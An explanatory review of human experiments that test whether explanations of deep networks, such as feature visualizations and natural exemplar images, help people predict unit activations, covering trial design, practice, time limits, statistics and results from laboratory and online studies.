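# Human Experiments on Explanations of Deep Networks: Design, Time Limits and Practice Trials

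## What the experiments measure

A deep network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "tabby cat", through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions of numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers can print every number and still not know why one photograph gets the label and a similar one does not. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, therefore build methods that produce explanations in the form of pictures, highlighted regions or sentences.

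Psychophysical experiments test whether such explanations are useful to people. Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how people's perceptions and judgements change as an experimenter changes what they see or hear. In these experiments, a participant studies an explanation and then predicts what the network, or one small part of it, will do with a new input. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

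### Units, activations and explanations

Many of these experiments concern convolutional networks, which process an image in successive layers, each containing many channels. A channel applies one filter at every position in the image and produces a grid of numbers, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) call a channel a unit and average its grid over all positions to get the unit's activation, so each image gives each unit a single number. Suppose a unit's activation is 4.1 for a photograph of a red striped awning and 0.2 for a photograph of a lake. The unit might respond to stripes, awnings or red cloth, and an explanation of the unit should show which.

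The easiest explanation to produce is a set of natural exemplars. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network and shows the ones that activate the unit most. A feature visualization is a synthetic image, produced by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting each pixel slightly to raise the unit's activation. Without further constraints the result looks like static, so designers add rules that push it towards smoother and more natural pictures. Critics doubt that the resulting picture still shows faithfully what drives the unit. Supporters argue that photographs alone may not reveal whether a unit responds to dog eyes or dog faces, because the two nearly always appear together, whereas an optimized image could in principle show the eye by itself.

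Saliency maps explain one output for one input. They mark the pixels that mattered most, usually by calculating how strongly the output would change with each pixel. Explanations can also be text. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares sentences that report which parts of the input mattered most with rationales that a language model writes about its own answer.

One channel often activates for several unrelated things, so some recent studies no longer explain single channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the original network's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of several thousand. Participants then see exemplars and visualizations of a feature, much as they would for a unit.

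### Why the answers have to be able to be wrong

An explanation can look convincing and have little to do with the network, so asking people whether they find it helpful is an easy but unreliable test. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use saliency maps as their main cautionary example. They describe a 2018 test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues reset all of a network's trained numbers to random values and drew the saliency maps again. Several popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and uses no information about the network. People find edges striking, so they would probably have liked these maps whether or not the network worked.

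Leavitt and Morcos ask for falsifiable hypotheses, which name in advance a result that would refute them. Their example starts from the sentence "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", which no experiment could contradict because "foundation" has no agreed meaning. They tighten it step by step into a prediction of how much accuracy a network should lose when a researcher switches off particular neurons. Claims about explanations can be made testable in the same way. The unfalsifiable claim "This picture explains the unit" can become the prediction that people who see the picture will pick the more strongly activating of two new photographs more often than people who do not see it. A few dozen participants may be enough to test this prediction. Leavitt and Morcos count the shortage of controlled experiments on people among the main obstacles to progress in the field.

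Two studies also give direct evidence that opinions are a poor substitute for scores. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), trained undergraduates rated explanations of text and table classifiers from 1 to 7 and also predicted the classifiers' outputs. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range includes zero, but it doesn't rule out a modest link. Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with newer networks. Of the six models they compared, participants felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, but scored lowest on DINOv2 when they had to click on the place in a new image where a feature was active.

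Few papers in explainable AI run any test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to collect 18,254 papers and preprints on the subject. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested human testing. The team read those, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 had carried out some form of human evaluation, or 0.7% of the whole. (A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126.)

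The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" and would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even if the count were ten times too low, the share would still be just 7%. The count also includes weak evaluations. Many of the 128 asked little more than whether people thought the method was explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Only a small part of the 128 are prediction experiments of the kind described here.

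### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The vocabulary for the tasks comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper distinguishes tests inside a real application, such as doctors making diagnoses, simplified tasks that lay people can do, and purely mathematical checks without people. It lists three simplified tasks.

- In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. This measures preference, in spite of a name that resembles the two-alternative forced choice described below.
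- In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output.
- In counterfactual simulation, people get an explanation, an input and the output, and must find a change to the input that would produce a different, specified output.

In forward simulation, the correct answer is whatever the network outputs, including its mistakes. If a network labels a husky "wolf", then "wolf" is the right prediction. But a participant who ignores the explanation and names the animal correctly will still be right whenever the network is. To counter this, Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. They also tested participants on different examples from the ones explained, because some explanations reveal the output and leave nothing to predict.

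In counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, every participant invents a different change. This makes the experiment harder to run, so researchers mostly simplify it. Hase and Bansal made the edits themselves and asked participants what the classifier would output for the edited input. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered by a plain square, and asked which version would activate the unit more.

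For a single unit, the reference images are the explanation, a query image is the input, and the activation is the output to predict. Few people could predict an exact activation, such as 4.1, so experimenters ask for a coarser judgment. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had participants grade 16 patches per image as low, medium or high, which took them an average of 25 minutes for two neurons. More often, experimenters use a two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant sees two query images and says which one activates the unit more.

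Psychophysicists favour this two-option format for reasons that predate deep networks. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* notes that a direct estimate mixes errors of perception with errors in the hand movement used to report it. With yes-or-no questions, a cautious person who says "no" whenever in doubt can score below a bolder person with equally good eyesight. Participants who must choose between two images can't default to "no", and a habit of clicking on the left does little harm as long as the correct image appears equally often on each side.

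### One trial, step by step

The following trial is invented, but its layout comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, University of Tübingen, 2020).

The participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that strongly activate one unit of the network, including a zebra crossing, a window blind, a deckchair and a radiator. The nine images on the left activate it least, and include fog, a bedsheet and a bowl of soup. In the middle are two query images she has never seen, a park bench with wooden slats and a snowfield. She decides that the images on the right share parallel bars, notices the slats and clicks on the bench. The same click rates her confidence from 1 to 3. The computer stores her choice, her confidence and her reaction time, measured from the start of the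 trial to her answer. The unit's activation is 6.3 for the bench and −1.1 for the snowfield, so her answer is correct.

The participant did not need to know what a unit is. Lay participants usually hear that a computer program has "favourite" images and that they should find another. She also did not need the right concept, and would have scored the same point if she had thought the unit tracks garden furniture.

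She could also have answered correctly by elimination, since the snowfield looks like the fog and the bedsheet. Colin and colleagues tested how well people do by elimination. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000, which give almost no information about the unit. If elimination didn't help, participants would have scored about 50%, the level of chance. They scored 60.0% on units of ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units of ViT-B/32. People can therefore score 60% in this layout without learning anything from the strongly activating images.

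### The parts of an experiment

An experiment has dozens of such trials. Practice trials come first and teach the task, and their answers do not count as data. The score comes from the main trials. Catch trials, scattered among the main ones, have an obvious answer, so a participant who gets them wrong is probably not paying attention. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), where participants matched clusters of images, each experiment mixed 4 catch trials into 100 main ones, and in each catch trial one option was identical to the target.

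Researchers also use practice and catch trials to decide whose answers to keep. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and analysed the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, passed all four catch trials and finished in a normal time. These criteria remove people who click at random, but they also limit the published score to people who could learn the task quickly, so it may not apply to the general public.

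Participants who receive feedback learn after a trial which answer was correct. In practice trials, feedback is part of the teaching. Some studies, such as the Tübingen laboratory study, also give it after main trials. Participants then keep learning during the main trials, and the score averages over people who are still improving. Only experiments that vary the training can measure how much it improves performance. Likewise, measuring the effect of time or the number of reference images requires varying them. An experiment that gives every participant five practice trials and no time limit measures performance under those conditions, but not the effect of either condition.

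To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers add a condition in which participants answer the same queries without seeing one. People often score above 50% in this condition because they draw on habits and general knowledge. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 63% of outputs on text and 71% on tables before they saw any explanations. If an explanation then raised accuracy to 72%, it would have added about nine points on text and one on tables.

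In a within-participant design, everyone works through all the conditions. Each person serves as their own comparison, and sharp-eyed participants cannot all end up in one condition by chance, so a small group is enough. However, people carry over what they learned in the first condition to the second, and researchers have to vary the order between participants to balance this out. In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition. This avoids carryover and lets another team add a new explanation method later without repeating the old conditions, but the experiment needs many more people. The Tübingen laboratory study used a within-participant design, and the 2021 online study by Zimmermann and colleagues used a between-participant design.

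### How much a score tells

A percentage from a few trials is a rough measurement. If a person's long-run rate of correct answers is $p$ and she answers $n$ independent trials, the standard error of her score, which is the typical distance between the score and the long-run rate, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.72$ and $n = 20$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 20} \approx 0.10$, or ten percentage points. Someone whose real rate is 72% will quite often score about 62% or 82% on 20 trials. If two conditions have 20 trials each, the standard error of the difference between them is about 14 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to two points for a single condition takes about 500 trials.

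Pooling answers from many people solves most of this problem. The control experiment by Colin and colleagues had 2,480 trials on ResNet-50, for which the formula gives a standard error of one percentage point, about what their published interval of 58.1% to 62.0% implies. But those trials came from only 62 people, and the formula treats every answer as independent. Answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty in pooled scores is usually somewhat larger than the formula gives.

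Percentages have a second defect, which is that they bunch up near the top. Signal detection theory offers a scale without a ceiling. Its starting point, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains for security screening, is that people reduce what they see to a single quantity of evidence, and that this evidence is noisy. Suppose that each query image produces some evidence of being the strongly activating one. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for both images, and the average evidence for the correct image is higher by an amount $d'$ (read "d-prime"). The participant picks whichever image has more. The difference between two such noisy quantities has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so she is right with probability $p = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Turned around, this gives her sensitivity:

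$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

| Proportion correct | d′ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 72% | 0.82 |
| 82% | 1.29 |
| 92% | 1.99 |

Going from 72% to 82% accuracy adds 0.47 to $d'$, and going from 82% to 92% adds 0.69, so two explanations that each raise accuracy by ten points may not have helped equally. The formula gives infinity at 100%, so it is of little use for very easy tasks. Most of the studies report plain percentages.

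Neither number measures how long people take to answer. People can answer quickly and make more mistakes, or slowly and make fewer, and instructions, payment or boredom will shift how they balance speed and accuracy. An explanation that leads to both faster and more accurate answers than another can still be ranked above it, but this trade-off makes ranking difficult when the more accurate explanation is also the slower one.

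A simple model shows how much extra time could raise accuracy. If a participant collects independent evidence at a steady rate, $d'$ grows with the square root of time, so four times as long doubles it. Doubling $d'$ from 0.82 to 1.65 raises accuracy from 72% to 88%. Real participants eventually run out of new evidence, so the model probably overstates the benefit of extra time. Even so, if people reached 80% with a written explanation in twelve seconds a trial and 72% with a picture in three, they might well have scored higher with the picture given equal time.

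## Laboratory experiments with unlimited time

Borowski and colleagues let participants look at every trial for as long as they liked. They ran two experiments in a laboratory at the University of Tübingen and released the results in October 2020. Earlier studies had asked people to predict a network's final output, and these were the first to ask people about units in its intermediate layers. The team tested feature visualizations made with a popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues had published in 2017. They included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline and were surprised by how well the exemplars did.

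### The task

The network was InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. It contains nine blocks called Inception modules, each with four parallel branches. Experiment I covered 45 units. The team drew 36 at random, one from each branch of each module, and added nine that looked especially easy to interpret.

To find photographs for the trials, the researchers ran 50,000 ImageNet images through the network and ranked them by activation for each unit. The query images came from the two ends of this ranking. The wrong answer was always one of the 20 images that activated the unit least. The correct answer ranked between 91st and 110th from the top, because a small programming error had shrunk the pool of strongly activating images from 200 to 110. These ranks are still within the top 0.25%, so participants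 never had to choose between two photographs with similar activations.

The natural condition had the same layout as the zebra-crossing trial described earlier, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. The synthetic condition replaced these with feature visualizations, nine optimized by computer to raise the activation and nine to lower it. The queries were photographs in both conditions. In the no-explanation condition, participants saw only the two queries. Each person did 45 main trials per condition. All three conditions used the same units but different query photographs, so remembering a photograph from one condition did not help in the next.

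Before the session, the first author explained the task to each participant in person and made sure they understood it. Participants then sat in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, 60 cm from the screen, and began with practice trials on units that did not appear again. They had no time limit. After every trial, including the main ones, a green frame marked the correct image.

### Scores in Experiment I

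Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references ($d' = 1.29$), 92% with natural references ($d' = 1.99$), and close to 50% without references. They also reported high confidence much more often with natural references, at least on the trials they got right.

The published margins of error, which are two standard errors, are 4 points for the synthetic score and 2 for the natural one. Ten people with 45 trials each give 450 answers per condition. If all ten had been equally good, the formula for independent answers would predict margins of 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the participants' scores varied hardly more than they would by chance. That is reassuring for such a small group, though the group was also uniform, with an average age of 27.

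The feature visualizations clearly helped participants, raising accuracy by about 30 points over the no-explanation condition. That condition also shows that participants could not get the answer from the query photographs alone. It cannot show whether participants used elimination, however, because that strategy requires weakly activating references, which the condition lacks. In interviews afterwards, a few participants described using this strategy, and part of the 30 points probably comes from it. People scored up to 60% by such means in a control experiment by Colin and colleagues, but that experiment used other networks, so its result cannot simply be subtracted here. Elimination may also explain part of the gap between 82% and 92%, if weakly activating photographs are easier to recognize as a group than weakly activating synthetic images.

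Accuracy was fairly high throughout the network and slightly lower in the first and last modules. Differences between individual units were larger. All ten participants answered correctly, with both kinds of reference, on some units that separated dogs from humans, food from cats or round shapes from angular ones. On one unit, only four of the ten were right with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. On another, the result was reversed. With ten answers per unit these counts are noisy, but they suggest that natural exemplars are not better for every unit. The authors found that the difficult units tended to have very varied reference images, or references that shared a feature with each query image. For example, a photograph of a frog matched the strongly activating references in its earthy colours and the weakly activating ones in its eyes. The authors also admit that participants'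 correct answers often surprised them, and that they could not explain how participants had found the right image.

Experiment II had 23 participants and also varied the number of reference images. With the same layout as Experiment I and nine references on each side, participants scored 91% with natural references and 72% with synthetic ones. The natural score is almost the same as before, but the synthetic score is ten points lower, too large a drop for sampling error alone. Experiment II drew its 80 units from only five of the nine modules and hand-picked none of them, which may explain some of the drop. Whatever the cause, the 82% from Experiment I is less stable than its margin of error suggests.

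### Why the scores are upper bounds

To help participants perform as well as possible, the team chose query images from the extremes, gave feedback and set no time limit. It showed nine references rather than four because people in pilot experiments preferred nine.

An engineer who uses feature visualizations at work has fewer advantages than the experiment's participants. Most photographs activate a unit moderately, so she will often want to compare images whose activations are much closer together than those in the experiment. She also gets no feedback on her guesses. She will probably do worse than 82%. Borowski and colleagues warn that their scores may not carry over to less favourable conditions, and they describe the design as a way to approximate an upper bound on how helpful the explanations are.

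Such an upper bound is most informative when it is low. If people fail with extreme images, feedback and unlimited time, the explanation is unlikely to help them anywhere else. A high score doesn't show how well people would do in ordinary use. Klein and Brendel later sought an upper bound too, using a harder task in which participants had to match five sets of exemplars. They reported their negative conclusion in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

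The bound is approximate because the team could have made the task even easier. It lists some ways to do so, such as tuning the optimization of the synthetic images to each layer, telling participants where in the network a unit sits, or showing synthetic and natural references together. Colin and colleagues used the last option in 2026 with newer networks. Their participants saw one synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps for every feature. This gave them a fuller explanation but did not produce a separate score for each part.

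The upper-bound argument applies to each score, not to the difference between them. With less extreme queries, both scores would fall, and the ten-point gap could shrink or grow. It might well grow at first, because the natural score of 92% is close to the ceiling, which limits how large its advantage can be. In Experiment II, the other condition's score dropped to 72% while the natural score held steady, which shows how easily the gap can change.

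### Reaction times without a deadline

On correctly answered trials, participants took about 3.7 seconds less on average with natural references than with synthetic ones. They had no deadline, so their reaction times reflect how long they took to feel ready to answer, not how they coped with time pressure. This depended on how quickly they found evidence in the images and how sure they wanted to be before clicking.

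How participants are paid can also affect how long they take. The Tübingen laboratory paid experts 15 euros and lay people 10 euros an hour, so nobody lost money by taking their time. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online, paying participants a fixed fee, and found 84% correct answers with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones. The online participants were about as fast as the laboratory group with natural references but faster with synthetic ones. Some of the 3.7 seconds may therefore reflect patience with difficult pictures, which people show more in a laboratory than at home.

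Participants were both faster and more accurate with natural references. Their higher accuracy therefore did not come from taking more time, and the two conditions are easy to rank.

If $d'$ grows with the square root of time, then to reach 92% on the synthetic images, participants would have needed $(1.99/1.29)^2 \approx 2.4$ times as long as they took. They were free to take that long but chose not to. They may have felt that they had seen everything there was to see, in which case the square-root model no longer applies and extra time would not have helped. Or they may just have been tired of looking. Their comments fit both explanations: a few called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said that their first gut feeling about them was more reliable. It would take an experiment with different time limits to tell these explanations apart, or to find out how far the scores would fall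 if people had, say, five seconds.

A long reaction time can also indicate care. In their online study of covered image patches, Zimmermann and colleagues took average times of roughly 4 to 9 seconds as evidence that people were deciding carefully and not clicking at random. Because a confusing explanation can also slow people down, researchers need the accuracy scores to tell which is the cause.

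The catch trials suggest that wandering attention did not cause the slow answers. In these trials, one query was an exact copy of a reference image. Participants missed 2 of 180 in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II, and nobody missed more than two. The team had planned to discard blocks of trials from inattentive participants but saw no need to. Catch trials only show that participants were paying attention, because a person can pass them without any idea of what the unit responds to.

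### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

All the participants in Experiment I were experts, so their scores might have depended on knowing how networks behave. Experiment II tested this with ten experts and thirteen people without such knowledge. The authors expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference between the groups ($p = 0.44$). Both groups did better with natural references.

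More specific experience made no clear difference either. With synthetic references, experts who had worked with feature visualizations did worse than other experts in Experiment I and better in Experiment II. Some of these subgroups contained a single person, so neither trend means much. Computational neuroscientists scored about the same as machine learning researchers, although the team had thought they might do better because many of them know similar synthetic images from research on the brains of monkeys and rodents.

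These results are less surprising given how simple the task is. According to Borowski and colleagues' project page, participants only have to judge which of the middle images is more similar to those on the right. Most people can compare pictures, and knowing what a convolution is doesn't make them better at it.

A small advantage for experts remains possible. Suppose that people within each group differ with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

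$$5 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{13}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points},$$

and a real difference of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed. A difference of ten points would almost certainly have shown up. This was good enough for practical purposes, and Zimmermann and colleagues later cited the result in support of recruiting lay people online.

The nine hand-picked units were included because publications tend to show the most attractive visualizations, which may not be representative of the thousands that a network could yield. Most of the nine came from an overview that Olah and colleagues had compiled, and the Tübingen team chose the rest. Participants scored slightly higher on them than on the random units. The difference was not significant for synthetic references ($p = 0.18$) or natural ones ($p = 0.59$) when tested separately, but a combined analysis gave $p =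 0.035$. There is probably a small effect, but its cause is uncertain because all nine units came from the same type of branch, while the random ones came from all four types.

### Did participants improve with practice?

Borowski and colleagues varied neither practice nor time, so their data cannot show how much either contributed to the scores. There is some weak, indirect evidence about practice.

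At the end of Experiment I, participants repeated six of the main trials for each condition. They mostly gave the same answers as before with synthetic and natural references, but were only moderately consistent without references. Accuracy rose most in the no-explanation condition, rose a little with natural references, and fell slightly with synthetic ones.

This is not a clean measurement of learning because of how the trials were chosen. One passage of the paper describes them as chosen at random, but the more detailed account of the results describes them as the three on which the participant had been most confident and the three on which she had been least confident. Her confidence depended partly on luck, such as whether she happened to notice a telling detail. A second look would therefore, on average, give her better evidence on the trials where she had been very unsure, raising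 her score without any learning, and worse evidence on the trials where she had been very sure. The six trials mix both effects, and nobody knows which was larger.

Feedback is a bigger problem. Participants had already seen the green frame around the correct image, and many said afterwards that they remembered the repeated trials. Anyone who remembers the frame can click on the right photograph without understanding the unit any better. This fits the large gain in the no-explanation condition, where participants could learn little about a unit without reference images but could still remember the answer. It also fits the moderate consistency, since people who correct their earlier mistakes give different answers the second time.

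The samples are also small. Each condition has 60 answers, six from each of ten people, and at an accuracy of 82% the standard error is about five percentage points. The slight rise with natural references and the slight fall with synthetic ones could both be noise.

The ratings of intuitiveness avoid the problem of remembered answers, but they measure opinion. Participants saw a unit's feature visualizations next to photographs that strongly activated it, and used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs. They did this for three units, which were also hand-picked. Opinions differed widely, and the average was close to neutral. In Experiment II, participants gave ratings before and after the main trials. The average rose slightly, but the change was significant for only one of the three units. The session therefore did little to make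 feature visualizations seem more intuitive. The ratings don't show whether people got better at using them, because ratings of explanations predict scores poorly.

The interviews are the best evidence that participants did learn something. Participants described looking for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects, and most had changed their strategy during the experiment. The lay participants especially stressed that feedback after each trial had helped them find new strategies. If they are right, a group without feedback would have scored lower, but people can be wrong about what helped them, and a new strategy is not necessarily a better one.

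A proper test would need units whose answers no participant has seen. Researchers could compare accuracy on these units early and late in a session, showing them to each person in a different order, or they could train one group for longer than another and test both on the same material.

### Do natural queries favour natural references?

The query images were photographs in every condition, so critics can object that natural references had an unfair advantage. Photographs resemble one another in lighting, background and subject, so a participant may be able to match them without knowing what drives the unit. With synthetic references, the participant first has to work out what in a photograph might correspond to a swirling pattern.

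The crudest version of this shortcut is to match by category, for example by picking the dog because the references are mostly dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this in their later study, which used 18 of the same units with newly selected photographs, and found that the references seldom had the same ImageNet label as the query. Category matching is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people could still benefit from similar scenery or colours.

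The synthetic reference images also activate their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization as soon as an image reached the activation of a typical strong photograph. The resulting images had little contrast and showed almost nothing recognizable, so comparing them with photographs at equal activation would have made the visualizations look worse.

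The authors respond to the objection by saying that explanations are mainly meant to tell people how a network behaves on natural inputs, and that the task reflects this. They add that supporters of feature visualization see it as a strength that the images need not look natural, because this supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the images should have helped people predict activations for photographs, but they helped less than other photographs did.

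This is a good answer for anyone choosing an explanation for practical use, but it doesn't show why the synthetic images did worse. They may contain less information about how the unit responds to photographs, or present that information in a form that people find hard to read.

Later work gives some support to the first possibility. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how networks process feature visualizations and photographs, and found that the two activate largely different units. Natural exemplars pass this check trivially because they are photographs. The team also built an extreme case by adding a few units to InceptionV1. In the altered network, a unit that responds to feathers in photographs could have a visualization that shows a doughnut. Scrambling the visualizations of the whole last layer in this way only reduced the network's accuracy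 from 69.1% to 68.7%. A participant who studied the doughnut would do badly on photographs of feathers, and it would be odd to blame the test for that. No one had altered the network in the Tübingen experiments, so this example shows only that such a failure is possible.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a theorem about a task similar to the participants'. Someone who knows only which inputs activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, cannot in general tell whether a new input's activation is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. This is consistent with people scoring 82%, because the theorem covers every function a network could compute and every possible input, whereas participants judged photographs from the two ends of the ranking for units of one trained network. Their success depended on the units behaving fairly regularly between the reference images and the queries.

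Borowski and colleagues tested only one visualization method, and newer ones exist. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 online participants did the covered-patch task from the 2021 online study, and the choice of visualization method significantly affected their accuracy. *VITAL* (2025) reports that its 58 participants understood images from its new method better than those from competing methods. The 82% figure therefore applies to the 2017 method, and newer methods may score higher. But a new method would have to beat natural exemplars as well as older visualizations to overturn the Tübingen result.

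Comments from reviewers and audiences also led the Tübingen group to the covered-patch task of Zimmermann and colleagues. Both queries in this task come from the same photograph, so participants can no longer succeed by recognizing which scene looks more like the references.

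## Online experiments with practice to a set standard

The covered-patch task needed more people than a laboratory can easily test, so Zimmermann and colleagues moved to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for a fee. They first tested 260 participants there to check whether natural exemplars would again beat feature visualizations. An appendix to their 2021 paper describes this replication.

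### The laboratory comparison on Mechanical Turk

Online participants did the same task as in the first Tübingen experiment. In the laboratory, ten people had each worked through every condition, whereas online 130 people saw only natural references and another 130 saw only synthetic ones. The team cut the 45 units to nine, one from each Inception module and all from the same type of branch. A session consisted of one worked example, two practice trials, nine main trials and three catch trials, and took less than four minutes on average. Written instructions replaced the conversation with the first author.

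The team reused the laboratory photographs, giving each laboratory participant's trials for the nine units to 13 online participants in each condition, so an unlucky choice of images cannot explain a difference between the two experiments. The team chose 130 people per condition because it had calculated beforehand that this number would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one in the laboratory.

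Participants chose correctly in 84% of trials with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones, each with a margin of 3 points. This difference in accuracy was about twice as large as in the laboratory, but the difference in $d'$ increased much less, from 0.70 in the laboratory to 0.86 online.

The replication shows that the advantage of natural exemplars doesn't depend on expertise, a darkened room or a long session. Accuracy with synthetic references, however, was lower online (65%) than in the two laboratory experiments (82% and 72%). Zimmermann and colleagues' conclusion that the environment does not influence the task's outcome is therefore right about which explanation works better, but too strong about accuracy.

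Lack of practice could explain the drop. Laboratory participants had 45 trials per condition, with feedback after each, to learn to read the synthetic images. The laboratory design may also have helped them because it used the same units in every condition. Anyone who did the natural condition first may already have known that a unit responds to stripes, for example, before seeing its feature visualizations. Online participants saw only one kind of reference, so they had no such help. The team changed the setting, the people, the design and the amount of practice all at once, so the replication cannot separate these causes.

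It gave researchers a reason to trust online data for this task. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a later comparison of nine networks, also relied on crowd workers.

### Which patch matters less?

In the main experiment, participants saw a photograph that strongly activates a unit and two copies of it, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. They had to choose the copy that activates the unit more, which is the one whose square hides less of what the unit responds to. The instructions explained this with a made-up example in which the reference images showed bird-like shapes and the photograph showed a bird and a dog. One square covered the bird and the other covered the dog. The copy with the covered dog is correct because the bird is still visible.

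For the real trials, a computer tried every position for the square and kept the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. Each side of the square was 40% as long as a side of the image, so the square hid 16% of the picture. The team compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering and found agreement for 97.8% of the images, so hiding part of the photograph disturbed the network very little.

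The experiment had five conditions with 50 people in each:

- nine feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method that the laboratory study had tested
- nine natural exemplars
- a mixture of five natural exemplars and four feature visualizations
- nine natural exemplars, blurred except for the square region that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images at all

All the references activated the unit strongly, so participants couldn't use the elimination strategy.

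Everyone first read the instructions and did practice trials in blocks of four. Participants with reference images had to repeat the practice until they got a whole block right, for at most five blocks. They received feedback during practice but not afterwards. They then did one main trial for each of 18 units, mixed with three catch trials. The team prepared ten sets of photographs for the main trials and gave each set to five people per condition.

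### Small gains from every kind of reference

Participants were right in 60% of trials without references and in 66% to 67% of trials with each of the four kinds of reference. (The paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualizations, but its results section and the Zimmermann and colleagues project page give 67%.) Accuracy without references differed significantly from accuracy with each kind, but the team found no significant difference among the four kinds.

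Scores this close together could mean that participants weren't trying. The two first authors therefore did all ten sets in all five conditions, and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. They had designed the task and had seen the same photographs repeatedly by the end, so they should have scored far higher if a lack of effort or experience had lowered the online participants' scores. The online participants also took longer when they had references, which suggests that they looked at them.

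The team then tested how well simple rules could do without using the unit. One rule is to pick the copy in which the main object is less covered. Three authors applied it by eye to all 180 photographs, with coin flips replacing their answers where the main object was unclear, and averaged 63% accuracy. A second rule, which needs no human judgement, is to pick the copy whose square covers the more uniform region, such as a patch of blue sky. It also reached 63%.

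So the references added at most four points to what a fixed rule achieves, and possibly fewer. When Zimmermann and colleagues combined the three authors' answers by majority vote, the main-object rule reached 70%, higher than the average participant with any kind of reference. The paper mentions this figure only in its appendix. It shows how much of the task people can solve just by knowing what networks trained on labelled objects tend to respond to. The references may still contain information, since a vote among three careful people is usually better than one person's answer.

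Participants probably relied on similar habits. The team measured how often two people, or a person and a rule, gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The values went up to 0.40, which corresponds to agreeing on 70% of trials if both sides are equally popular. Among the rules, participants agreed most with one that keeps visible whatever people are most likely to look at, as predicted by a model of human eye movements. People who saw only feature visualizations agreed relatively little with one another, perhaps because unfamiliar pictures leave more room for interpretation.

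### What this says about causal understanding

Supporters of feature visualization hold that an optimized image can isolate the cause of a unit's activation, whereas photographs cannot separate dog eyes from dog faces. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that anyone who knows the cause should be able to predict the effect of removing it. The task with covered patches tests this ability, so if the supporters are right, participants should do better with feature visualizations than with photographs.

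Feature visualizations did no better than photographs. Participants who used feature visualizations were correct 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those in the no-explanation condition, who had no references, and 50% expected by chance. Without the no-explanation condition, the 67% could easily have been mistaken for evidence of moderate causal understanding.

The natural exemplars led by 19 points in the replication, where the two queries were different photographs, but this lead also disappeared when both queries came from the same photograph. This fits the suspicion that participants in the earlier task partly matched scenery and colours. It could also mean that the new task is too hard, or its trials too ambiguous, for any explanation to stand out.

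The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the blurred references didn't help more than ordinary photographs, even though they marked the most important region of each exemplar and so nearly showed participants the answer for those images. Perhaps participants had already worked out what the exemplars had in common but couldn't find it in the new photograph. Or many trials may have had no answer that a person could reasonably find.

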